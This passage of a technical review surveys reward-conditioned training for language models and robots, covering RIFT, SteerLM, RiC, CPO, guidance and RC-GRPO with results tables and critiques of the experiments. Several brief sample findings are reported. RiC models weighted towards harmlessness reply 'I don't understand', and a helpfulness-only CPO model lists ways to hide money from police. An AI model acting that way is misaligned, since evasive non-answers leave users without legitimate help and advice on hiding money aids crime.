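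L = − Σ r · log π(y | x) for correct answers − Σ r · π(y | x) for wrong answers

A correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one −0.2. The second sum can't decrease without limit because a probability is never negative.

The researchers had each model write eight answers per problem and trained it on those answers. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

| Model and training problems | Before training | Filtering | DPO | RIFT |
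|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 22.5 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 29.0 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 29.5 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 22.5 | 35.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 29.0 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 29.5 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 42.9 |

RIFT leads in every row, but the comparison favours it in two ways. Filtering used a learning rate five times as high as RIFT's, so some of RIFT's gain may come from its lower rate. DPO was also trained on unusual pairs. The researchers paired each of the model's answers with the textbook solution and preferred the model's answer whenever it was correct, so in those pairs DPO learned to reject a correct solution. Increasing RIFT's penalty on wrong answers from 0.2 to 0.8 hardly changed its results, which suggests that the size of the penalty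 isn't critical.

Liu and colleagues found a smaller advantage for RIFT on general preference data. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 33.2 on three tests with RIFT and 31.4 with DPO.

### DPO with a requested score

Reward conditioning and DPO can also be combined. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, put a requested score in the prompt and then train on preference pairs. They do this because DPO doesn't account for how good the answers are. DPO pushes the model away from a very good answer when the two scores are 9 and 8, and teaches it to prefer a bad one when they are 1 and 0.

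The method turns each pair of answers into two training examples, one requesting each answer's score. For the wine-stain question, the full instructions scored 9 and the advice about salt scored 5. The full instructions are the preferred answer when the prompt requests a 9, and the salt advice is preferred when it requests a 5. In general, the preferred answer is the one whose score is closer to the requested score. Ordinary DPO then runs on the doubled data, and the developer requests a 10 when the model is used.

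Zhang and colleagues tried this with a data set in which GPT-4 had scored answers from 1 to 10.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT Bench | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B before training | 20.9 | 7.90 | 24.3 |
| DPO | 21.5 | 8.33 | 21.9 |
| DPO with requested scores | 31.2 | 8.47 | 30.1 |
| The same, half the prompts | 29.6 | 8.33 | 26.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B before training | 49.2 | 8.54 | 42.8 |
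| DPO | 50.7 | 8.54 | 35.8 |
| DPO with requested scores | 59.3 | 8.59 | 43.9 |
| The same, half the prompts | 53.1 | 8.66 | 41.3 |

The half-data rows use the same number of pairs as ordinary DPO, so the gain doesn't come just from doubling the data. Ordinary DPO also greatly reduced the probability of rejected answers that had scored above 5, and adding the requested scores made this drop smaller. On six academic tests, the new method beat ordinary DPO by less than a point on average for four of the five models and fell slightly behind for the fifth. It therefore seems to have improved the style and usefulness of answers more than the models' knowledge.

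The reversed pairs helped most when the reward model was weak. With a small reward model choosing the pairs, a Llama 3 8B model scored 41.8 on AlpacaEval after ordinary DPO. It scored 44.7 when the prompt contained only the preferred answer's score, and 48.2 when the researchers added the reversed pairs. With a stronger reward model, it scored 42.3 after ordinary DPO and 48.7 with the preferred answers' scores alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model often rejects good answers, and the reversed pairs keep the language model from unlearning them.

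They also compared their method with SteerLM, using the same data and starting model, and theirs had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval. This suggests that it helps to push the model away from answers that miss the request, which SteerLM 2.0 also does.

### Cost, stability and fresh samples

Reward conditioning's clearest advantage is its simplicity. A developer can score the answers once, unload the reward model and then run ordinary SFT.

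| Method | Language models in memory during training updates | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on recorded answers | 1 | None |
| RIFT | 1 | One batch |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 1 | One batch per round |
| DPO | 2 | None |
| PPO | 4 | Throughout |

PPO uses four models: the model in training, its reference copy, the reward model and the network that estimates expected scores. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, PPO used 11 times as many GPU hours as conditioning, although they say they hadn't fully optimised their PPO system. In the HelpSteer experiments, PPO took five times as much computing power as SteerLM. DPO needs far fewer computing resources than PPO, but in the RIFT experiments it needed 43 gigabytes of memory for the smallest Qwen model, compared with 20 for RIFT, mainly because of the reference copy. A developer can avoid most of this extra memory use by computing the copy's probabilities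 in advance, as with SteerLM 2.0.

PPO is also harder to tune. Hu and colleagues warn that a poor choice of learning rate or KL penalty can make the model collapse. SFT avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose which scores to request. In the HelpSteer2 work, requesting a 2 for complexity and verbosity gave better answers than the team's earlier setting of 4.

Sampling new answers during training reduces the compute savings, and it helps in some cases more than others. Quark relied heavily on fresh samples to lower toxicity, but Pandey and colleagues' win rate on dialogue rose by only half a point when they refreshed the 32 samples during training. Their first batch already had many answers to each prompt, sampled from the model they were training. Fresh samples probably matter more when the recorded answers come from other writers or include few good ones.

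Controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Mukherjee and colleagues and the RIFT team compared their methods with DPO and filtering, but not with reward conditioning or PPO. RC-GRPO combines reward conditioning with GRPO to train agents. In the most relevant recent test, by Luo and colleagues, a comment-conditioned model roughly matched GRPO in mathematics once it had trained on fresh samples.

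## How closely does the output follow the requested scores?

Suppose someone asks for an answer about removing a wine stain, with a helpfulness of 4 and a verbosity of 1 on HelpSteer's scale from 0 to 4. Three measurements are needed to check whether the answer matches the request. Direction is whether answers get longer as the requested verbosity rises. Calibration is whether raters would give this answer a verbosity of 1. Independence is whether helpfulness stays at 4 while verbosity changes. A model can pass one test and fail the others. If requests for a verbosity of 0, 2 and 4 produce answers that score 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, the direction is right but the calibration is poor.

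### Requested and achieved returns

Chen and colleagues plotted the return they requested from the Decision Transformer against the return it earned on Atari games and simulated robots. The two were highly correlated on every task, and on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker they matched almost exactly. The robot data came from agents that were still training, which probably helped. Such agents earn returns ranging from bad to fairly good, so the data included examples of most requested returns.

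On some Atari games, including Seaquest, the model scored higher than the best recorded episode when asked for a higher score. This is extrapolation, but the best Seaquest episode was probably easy to beat, since every method did very poorly on that game.

A return is a single number, so these plots can't test independence. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, requested many properties at once. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model on drug-like molecules written as text, each preceded by a list of up to 25 properties, such as weight and number of rings. They then gave the model property lists from 1,024 molecules outside the training data. It wrote valid molecules more than 99 per cent of the time, and on average a molecule had over 95 per cent of the requested properties.

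This is much closer control than anyone has shown for chat attributes, but the task was also easier. A program computes a molecule's properties exactly, so the labels contain no rater noise. Every requested combination of properties also belonged to a real molecule, so every request could be met.

### SteerLM's toxicity and humour settings

Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM's toxicity setting on 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They chose conversations with the most inappropriate replies and used only the opening turns. The Perspective API scored the model's answers from 0 to 1.

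| Requested toxicity | Average measured toxicity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.066 on the same prompts. SteerLM's toxicity rose with each increase in the requested score, but only by 0.04 in total, and more than half of that rise came between requested scores of 0 and 3. The paper gives no error ranges, so the last increase, of 0.008, could be due to chance.

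Perspective's scale differs from the one Open Assistant's volunteers used, so the test can't measure calibration precisely, but it does suggest that calibration is poor. The request was for the highest possible toxicity, yet the answers averaged 0.104, so at most about a fifth of them can have scored above 0.5.

SteerLM's default settings may explain part of this. They set quality and helpfulness to 9, and few volunteers would have given those marks to a toxic answer. If the researchers left the defaults in place, they requested a combination that was rare in the training data. They didn't report whether quality changed along with toxicity, so whether the two can be controlled independently remains untested.

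The humour test consists of two prompts. For "Tell me a joke", the model told one when humour was set to 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any jokes. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it gave a long list of activities at low humour settings. At 6 it added a cheeky reminder to brush your teeth, and at 9 it answered "By spending it with you, of course!"

These examples suggest that on some prompts the setting turns a behavior on or off rather than adjusting it gradually. The joke prompt also shows a side effect, because a reply that denies knowing any jokes is unhelpful. Dong and colleagues point out that such a reply could suit a chatbot with a formal persona.

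### When attributes move together

Correlated attributes are hard to set separately. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness and 0.06 with verbosity. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the averages and standard deviations that Wang and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how this affects a user.

Among answers with a helpfulness of 4, the average correctness is about 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. A correctness of 2 is nearly five standard deviations below that average, so the data contain almost no such answers. The average verbosity of answers with a helpfulness of 4 is about 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the model has plenty of examples with a verbosity of 1 or 3.

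Few people want an answer that is helpful but wrong, so the first limit matters little to users. But a user may well want a long explanation in simple language, and complexity and verbosity can be correlated too. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested this pair on summaries of Reddit posts, measuring verbosity by character count and complexity by a formula for reading difficulty. The correlation was 0.35. They also tested two general reward models with similar training data, whose scores had a correlation of 0.60.

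Their model couldn't properly trade off the scores in either pair. It seemed to follow one score and ignore the other. This may not matter much for the two general reward models, since both measure roughly the same thing and one answer can be best on both. The failure with verbosity and complexity is more worrying, because their correlation is 0.35 and so they differ in many examples.

When a combination of scores is missing from the data, the conditional probability isn't defined, and the output depends on how the network generalises. Peysakhovich and Berman saw this with their molecules. They wrote 24 formulas that reward different mixes of properties, worked out the ideal properties for each and requested them directly. This usually worked well, but for four formulas it did worse than reinforcement learning. The worst case was a request for a drug-like molecule with little affinity for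 fat, where the model scored lower than it did with no request.

### Turning preferences into requests

Users often know what matters to them without knowing which scores to request. Yang and colleagues designed Rewards-in-Context (RiC) for this situation. Like SteerLM, RiC trains a model by SFT with several scores in the prompt. The user then gives each reward a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and a program converts these into requested scores. With N rewards, a weight w of at least 1/N becomes a request for the highest score. A smaller weight becomes

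requested score = minimum + N · w · (maximum − minimum)

RiC rescales each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a minimum and maximum usually around −4 and 4. On this scale, a user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2 requests a helpfulness score of 4 and a harmlessness score of −0.8. A user who weights them equally requests 4 for both.

A simpler rule would make each request proportional to its weight. With equal weights, both requests would be 0, which means asking for an average answer on both measures. This rule did worse in the experiments.

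Few recorded answers score highly on several rewards at once, so RiC also generates its own. It requests the maximum for every reward except one, which gets a random value. Reward models score the new answers, and a filter removes any that fall below the 70th percentile on every reward. The model then trains on the rest and some of the original data.

Yang and colleagues measured success by the Pareto frontier, the set of results in which one reward can't rise without another falling. They trained Llama 2 7B and plotted the average scores for four pairs of rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, at different weights. RiC's frontier was better than those of two methods based on PPO. One trained a separate model for each set of weights. The other, Rewarded Soups, trained one model per reward and averaged the models' parameters.

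RiC was also far cheaper. The table shows the computation for two rewards and five sets of weights.

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| PPO for each set of weights | 5 | 1,477 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 623 |
| RiC, recorded answers only | 1 | 54 |
| RiC, two rounds of new answers | 1 | 153 |

RiC's starting point probably contributed to its large lead on the Reddit summaries, as Yang and colleagues suggest. RiC trained the base model directly, while the PPO methods started from an SFT model that had become less faithful to the original posts. The same reward models supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so the frontiers don't show whether people would prefer the answers.

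A model can achieve a good frontier without matching the requested scores closely. RiC's users request a 4 to push the model as far as it will go, and the comparison doesn't depend on the answer scoring 4. In a separate test with one reward, the achieved scores rose with the requested ones.

The sample answers also show that a model can satisfy a request for harmlessness by being unhelpful. With a high weight on harmlessness, RiC often wrote replies such as "I don't understand".

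### Control through preference training

Preference-based training can include requested scores too, as Zhang and colleagues' version of DPO does. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization* (CPO), begin with SFT on prompts that contain tags such as "Helpfulness:5". They then train with DPO, choosing the preferred answer in each pair according to the request. For a prompt with tags, an answer's total score is

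R = Σ ωᵢ · gᵢ

where ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i. If the user has requested a value cᵢ and the answer's score is pᵢ, then gᵢ = −λᵢ · |pᵢ − cᵢ|, so a miss in either direction counts against the answer. If the user has made no request for that attribute, gᵢ is simply pᵢ, and higher is better.

Suppose a user requests a helpfulness of 3 and says nothing about honesty. One answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 4 for honesty, and another scores 3 for both. If both attributes have a weight of 0.5 and λ is 1, the totals are 1 and 1.5. DPO then trains the model towards the second answer, even though the first scores higher on both attributes.

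CPO penalises a missed request directly, as does SteerLM 2.0. In tests on Mistral-7B, ordinary DPO made the model safer, but the tags had little effect on its answers. CPO preserved the control learned during SFT and improved the scores. Increasing λ strengthened the control further, but the quality of the answers rose at first and then fell. Guo and colleagues chose λ = 0.4.

Their main table is also an unusually clear test of independence. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10, with a different benchmark for each attribute. Curry-DPO, one of the baselines, trains on the attributes one after another.

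| Training and request | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| CPO, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| CPO, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| CPO, best request for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

Requesting an attribute raised it to the highest score in the table, but also changed the other scores. Requesting harmlessness instead of helpfulness lowered the helpfulness score by three points, and the reverse lowered the harmlessness score by nearly four.

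Guo and colleagues present the last row as their main result and conclude that CPO eases the conflict between the attributes. But that row uses a different request for each benchmark, and no single request in the table beats Curry-DPO's average. The result is useful when the type of prompt is known in advance, but much less useful for a general chatbot that must handle both ordinary requests and attempts to misuse it.

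Requesting scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together might work better. The paper gives one example, a question about hiding money from the police. With helpfulness and honesty set to 5, the model listed offshore accounts and shell companies. With harmlessness also set to 5, it advised against hiding money and suggested legal ways to protect it.

*Conditional Language Policy* (CLP), by Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), feeds the user's reward weights into the network's attention layers, whereas RiC only describes the desired rewards in the prompt (*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, 2026). CLP trains on rewards and covers many trade-offs with one model. *Conditioned Language Policy*, another version of the work, notes that developers don't have to train or maintain a separate model for each trade-off.

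On two summarisation data sets, CLP's models Pareto-dominated existing methods, doing at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. This doesn't establish a ranking of CLP, RiC and CPO, because RiC reports reward-model scores for Llama 2, while CPO reports GPT-4's scores for Mistral on other benchmarks.

HoE (2025) selects and combines small add-on modules according to the user's preferences. *One Model for All* (2026) argues that ordinary PPO training commits a model to one average preference chosen by the developer, and aims to train a single model that can follow many. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) combines this idea with group-relative training, as in GRPO. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* adapts the same approach to let users set how cautious the model should be.

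### Strengthening a request with guidance

A developer can also make a trained model follow a label more strongly without training it again. The technique, classifier-free guidance, comes from image generation. It requires a model that can predict the next token both with and without the label, which developers arrange by leaving the label out of some training examples. At use, the program compares the two predictions and exaggerates the difference:

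guided probability ∝ p(token) · [p(token | label) / p(token)]^γ

Guidance with γ at 1 is ordinary conditioning, and larger values shift the probabilities further in the same direction. In the earlier example of three answers with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, conditioning on "good" gave them probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. If each answer were a single token, guidance would give 0, 0.43 and 0.57 with γ at 2, and 0, 0.27 and 0.73 with γ at 3. Guidance therefore removes the limit that the label's frequency places on ordinary conditioning.

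Peysakhovich and Berman explain when this amounts to a step of policy improvement. In reinforcement learning, the Q-value of an action is the reward to expect from taking it and then following the old policy. A step of policy improvement makes actions with higher Q-values more likely. If the reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for any other, a token's Q-value is the chance that the finished answer will be good. By Bayes' rule,

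Q(token) = P(good | text so far) · p(token | good) / p(token)

The first factor is the same for every possible next token, so guidance multiplies each token's probability by Q^γ, apart from rescaling. This is a step of policy improvement. Peysakhovich and Berman credit Frans and colleagues (2025) with this result for two-valued labels. The result assumes a perfectly trained model and covers only one step, because the Q-values describe what would happen if the old policy wrote the rest of the text.

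Their own method extends guidance to any formula that rewards a mix of properties. It helps a chemist who knows how much of one property is worth giving up for another, but not which combination is achievable. The program samples n property lists from real molecules and scores each with the chemist's formula. It then standardises the scores, much as GRPO does, and adjusts every token:

new log score = log p(token) + (γ/n) · Σ r̂(y) · [log p(token | y) − log p(token)]

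Here r̂(y) is the standardised score of property list y. Lists with above-average scores attract the model, and the others repel it.

With more than two outcomes, the method only approximates a step of policy improvement. It averages logarithms, whereas the exact Q-value averages ratios, so it undervalues tokens that are much more likely under some outcomes than under others. It also samples the lists from the whole data set, regardless of which outcomes are still likely given the part of the molecule already written.

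The table shows the results for the 24 formulas. A score of 0 is the average for the model without guidance, and 1 is what the score would be with the ideal properties.

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting the ideal properties | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Guidance with 2 property lists | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Guidance with 8 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Guidance with 64 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | 0.59 | 0.51 |
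| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |

When someone knows the right target, requesting it directly generally works better than guidance. Otherwise, guidance with 64 lists roughly matches 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning and needs no new training for a new formula. Guidance is slow, however, because every list needs another run of the network for each token. Longer reinforcement learning has a higher mean, partly because for a few formulas it found molecules unlike anything in the data. This could be either good optimisation or exploitation of the formula.

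The researchers tested their method on molecules because they found few real trade-offs in standard chat data, where attributes such as helpfulness and humour are mostly independent and harmful answers are rare. It is therefore unclear whether the method would help a chatbot.

### Asking in ordinary words

Chatbots now follow written instructions well, so a user could ask for a short or funny answer in the prompt. Castillo and colleagues included prompting in their tests of Mancelle-3B, where models had to work a given concept into their answers. The table shows the concept scores without an attack, on a scale from 0 to 2.

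| Model and method | Concept score |
|---|---|
| Pythia, asked in the prompt | 0.45 |
| Pythia, further trained to follow such requests | 1.61 |
| Pythia, trained on SteerLM-style labels | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked in the prompt | 1.19 |
| Mancelle-3B, labels from pretraining on | 1.31 |

Asking Pythia for particular scores had little effect until the researchers trained it on examples of such requests. They say the comparison gives the trained version an advantage, but its lead over the SteerLM-style version is large. Without special training for the task, Qwen matched the requested scores nearly as well as Mancelle-3B, and its answers were better overall.

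Mancelle-3B's main advantage is still its resistance to attack. Castillo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second attacker to remove the concept from the answers. It succeeded for 21 of 47 concepts with the request-trained Pythia, 11 of 33 with the SteerLM-style version and 2 of 37 with Mancelle-3B.

This experiment tests whether a concept appears, not whether an answer hits a particular score. Written requests may be less effective for setting the level of quality. In Luo and colleagues' mathematics test, an ordinary Qwen still solved most of the problems when asked for bad answers, while their comment-trained model gave bad answers as requested. A developer who needs realistic mistakes, for instance to test a grading program, would get them more reliably from the comment-trained model.

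## What does reward conditioning add to reinforcement learning for agents?

Reward conditioning began as a way to avoid reinforcement learning, but researchers who train agents now often combine the two. For language models that use tools, reward tokens can make practice attempts more varied, which gives GRPO more to learn from. A method for robots stays closer to the original idea by training the policy with supervised learning, although it needs value estimates to produce the labels.

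### When every attempt gets the same score

An agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, because their relative scores are all zero. Suppose the agent has to move a report into an archive folder and delete a temporary file, and it earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If all four attempts in a group succeed, or all four fail, the group provides no training signal.

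Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue in *RC-GRPO* that ordinary SFT makes this problem worse, because a model trained to copy expert solutions does nearly the same thing every time. If it picks the expert's action 99 per cent of the time and a task takes ten steps, all attempts in a group of five will match the expert's about 60 per cent of the time. Those groups waste computation, but they are a less serious loss than groups in which every attempt fails, because the model has little left to learn from tasks it already solves.

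Their method, RC-GRPO, has two stages. The first is SFT on 720 successful episodes and 720 failed ones, with a high-reward or low-reward token in each prompt. The successes are the benchmark's own reference solutions, and the failures come from attempts by Qwen2.5-7B. In one failure, the agent copies a file instead of moving it. An episode counts as a success only if everything ends up in the right state and the agent has made every required tool call with the right parameters.

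The second stage is GRPO on the same tasks. Before each attempt, the program adds one of the two tokens to the prompt, chosen at random with equal probability. It then compares all the attempts in the group, regardless of their tokens. The table shows two possible groups of four attempts.

| Token | Reward, group A | Relative score | Reward, group B | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
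| High | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Low | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Low | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

With high tokens alone, group A might have been four successes and taught the model nothing. Zhong and colleagues prove that mixing the tokens keeps the rewards varied. If a group has G attempts, a share p of the tokens are high, and the average rewards under the two tokens differ by d, then

average variance within a group ≥ (G − 1)/G · p(1 − p) · d²

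But varied rewards are not always informative. In group A, both high-token attempts get +1 regardless of what they did. If the high token always leads to success, these updates cancel out on average, because making one successful solution more likely makes the others less likely. Group B is more useful because one high-token attempt succeeded and the other failed. If all the high-token attempts fail, the low-token ones will probably fail too, and the group still provides no training signal.

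GRPO also penalises low-token attempts for failing, even though the low token is meant to produce failed attempts. The KL penalty pulls the model back towards what it learned in the first stage, but the low token may still become less closely tied to failure. Because one network handles both tokens, what it learns from low-token attempts may carry over to the high token, which the developer uses at inference.

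### Results on tool calling

Zhong and colleagues tested RC-GRPO on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where an agent manages files, support tickets and social media posts over several steps. The table shows the share of test tasks each model completed.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None on these tasks | 11.25% | 0% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
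| SFT, then GRPO with mixed tokens | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Labelled fine-tuning, then GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Labelled fine-tuning, then GRPO with mixed tokens | 85.00% | 48.75% |

Most of the gain came from the first stage, which added 25 points for Qwen and 11.25 for LLaMA. Mixing the tokens during GRPO added another 11.25 and 2.5. Without the first stage, the tokens didn't help, presumably because the model had never learned what they meant.

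The test set has only 80 tasks, so each one is worth 1.25 points. With labelled fine-tuning, Qwen solved 20 more tasks, too many to attribute to chance in the choice of tasks. Mixing the tokens added another nine. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95 per cent interval of about −1 to 24 points for the gain from mixing. LLaMA solved only two more tasks with mixing, which is very weak evidence that mixing helps.

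The training settings also differed. Labelled fine-tuning made five passes over 1,440 episodes and ordinary SFT made two passes over 720, so the labelled version processed five times as many examples. The listed batch size was 256 for GRPO with mixed tokens and 64 for ordinary GRPO. Zhong and colleagues didn't report a model trained for as long on the successes alone, or one trained on all the episodes without tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the extra training. They also didn't report a score after labelled fine-tuning alone, which would show how much reinforcement learning was needed.

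The test tasks may also overlap with the training tasks. The benchmark has 200 numbered tasks, each in four versions, such as one with a missing parameter. The paper describes a split that keeps all versions of a task together, which should put 20 of each version in the test set. The test set actually has 17, 18, 22 and 23, so some tasks probably appear in both sets in different versions. Any overlap would matter most for the comparison with commercial models, which didn't train on these tasks. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 61.25 per cent.

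Zhong and colleagues have some evidence that the tokens did more than make the model act randomly. In Qwen's best run, the randomness of its choices, measured by entropy, fell by about half while its rewards rose. Their evidence for greater variety within groups is weaker. They report an average gap of 3.58 between the highest and lowest relative scores with mixed tokens, and 3.46 without. But that gap can't exceed 2.5 in a group of five attempts that each earn 0 or 1, so the reported figures may describe whole training batches instead.

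### Varied attempts without deliberate failures

The attempts in a group can also differ in style rather than quality. *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) found that a robot's attempts grew more alike during GRPO while its success rate levelled off too early. When trained on the 512 most varied of 1,024 attempts per update, the robot learned about as well as from all 1,024, and much better than from an ordinary set of 512.

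To get this variety without discarding attempts, they sorted video of human demonstrations into six clusters and gave each cluster a token. In one clothes-folding cluster, the person first straightened a crooked garment, and in another, the person smoothed it after folding. The robot model learned to imitate each cluster when given its token, then practised with different tokens. A second network learned to choose a token from the first camera image and the instruction.

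On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, this raised the average success rate to 98.2 per cent, from 96.8 per cent for GRPO with the same number of attempts. The largest gain, from 95.2 to 97.8 per cent, was on the longest tasks. On four tasks with real robots, the method with the tokens succeeded five more times in 80 trials than a similar method without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

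These tokens carry no reward information, so ExToken isn't strictly reward conditioning. But it suggests that conditioning can improve practice even when no token prompts the agent to fail. That could matter for a physical robot, which might break something in a deliberately bad attempt.

### Better or worse than expected

When a robot folds laundry or makes coffee, an episode lasts several minutes and contains both good and bad actions, so its overall result is a poor label for any single action. Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π∗0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that grips an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle and only later struggles to insert it.

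Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, label actions by their advantage instead. Their method, Recap, trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot earns −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty if the episode fails. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict the rest of the return from the current images and instruction. For a successful episode, this is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action is then

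advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value after them − value before them

Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps just before the robot grips the filter holder. Fifty steps later, the robot is holding it at a bad angle and the prediction is 90 more steps. The advantage is −50 − 90 + 100 = −40, because the task will now take 40 steps longer than expected. Over the next fifty steps the robot corrects its grip, and the prediction drops to 20. The advantage of the correction is −50 − 20 + 90 = +20.

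A label for the whole episode would be the same for the bad grip and the correction. Return-to-go can still be low for a good action taken in a bad situation. The advantage avoids both problems and reduces the effect of luck, because the value function averages over many possible endings.

The training text includes "Advantage: positive" if an action's advantage is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model trains on all the actions, but the developer always requests a positive advantage when using it, so nobody has to guess an achievable return for each task or update the request as the robot works. Kumar and colleagues had already found in 2019 that advantage labels worked better than return labels, but with much smaller networks and simulated robots.

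After learning from demonstrations, the robot practises, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. They can also take over to correct a mistake, and every action in a correction gets a positive label. Both networks then train again on everything collected so far. A positive label means that an action is better than the usual behaviour in this data, so each round improves on the previous data but may not find the best possible behaviour.

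### How much of this is still reinforcement learning?

Like the Decision Transformer, Recap trains by supervised learning. Its policy learns only by imitating labelled actions, and its value function learns by predicting recorded outcomes. It doesn't use a policy gradient, the kind of update that PPO and GRPO use to make successful actions more likely. But it still relies on value estimates and repeated practice, which the Decision Transformer does without, and Amin and colleagues call it reinforcement learning.

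Avoiding policy gradients is especially useful for this kind of robot model, which produces movements by flow matching, or gradually turning random noise into a plan. PPO needs the probability of each movement, which is hard to calculate with flow matching. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) also describes conditioning on value estimates as a way to avoid policy gradients, which are unstable and need a lot of data on large robot models. It extends the idea by conditioning the policy on predicted future states as well as values.

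Practice with Recap more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with the model trained on demonstrations. It also cut failures by about half. Success rates reached at least 90 per cent on every main task except the varied laundry. In a stricter test, where a T-shirt's collar had to be centred and facing upwards, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections.

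Amin and colleagues also trained models with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression on the data they collected for Recap. Both folded far fewer T-shirts and shorts per hour than Recap. The regression model had a reasonable success rate but worked slowly, perhaps because the weighting largely ignores poor actions. PPO was at a disadvantage because the data came from people and older models, and the researchers had to limit its updates tightly to keep training stable.

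In an updated version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) tested training on only demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own attempts. This gave worse results on the same laundry task, so people's examples can't account for all of the improvement. The labels added 5 to 10 per cent to training time but no time when the robot is in use, because the value function isn't needed once training ends. The researchers say they haven't systematically tested several choices, including the threshold and the rule that corrections are always positive.

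### Does the robot follow the label?

Outside researchers have had to test Recap through reproductions. *RePO-VLA* (2026) uses an open-source one, noting that the official code wasn't available, and cautions that its comparison doesn't show that either method is better overall.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, tested advantage labels on two real robots, one stacking bowls and one hanging up keys. For each task they had 100 clean demonstrations and 100 in which the demonstrator made mistakes and tried again. They ran 30 trials of each trained model.

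| Training | Bowls | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the clean demonstrations | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Imitation of all the demonstrations | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Recap-style labels as text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| ALIGN labels as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN labels in every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

The Recap-style labels made no difference for the bowls but raised successes for the keys from one to eight. This comparison tests only the labelling, without the rounds of practice that are central to Recap.

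Wang and colleagues' own labels come from a network that takes two moments in an episode and directly predicts whether the robot made enough progress between them. On bowl stacking, it identified 79 per cent of the moments people had marked as useful, compared with 71 per cent for the Recap-style labels. Thresholding the difference between two uncertain value estimates can easily turn a small error into a wrong label.

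They also found that changing the text label only weakly affected the movements the model predicted. The label has to pass through the language part of the model before it reaches the part that controls the arms. When they used the label to adjust the signals in every layer of the control part, the robots succeeded in 11 more of the 60 trials. Srivastava and colleagues had solved a similar problem in much the same way.

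The main comparison omits a useful baseline, imitating only the actions with positive labels. Without it, we can't tell whether the robot learned from the negative examples or only benefited from having them separated from the positive ones.

### Conditioning on the reward function

A developer can also tell an agent which reward to maximise instead of how much reward to earn. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) call this reward conditioning in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, although it differs from the method the Decision Transformer made popular. Conditional Language Policy similarly gives a language model a user's reward weights.

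Suppose a walking robot's reward is its speed minus w times its effort. A step with a speed of 3 and an effort of 5 earns 2.5 if w is 0.1, but only 1 if w is 0.4. The agent acts under one main value of w, and the program stores the speed and effort separately. During training, the program recalculates the reward of old steps under other values of w and gives the agent each value as an input. One recorded step can therefore teach the agent about many reward functions.

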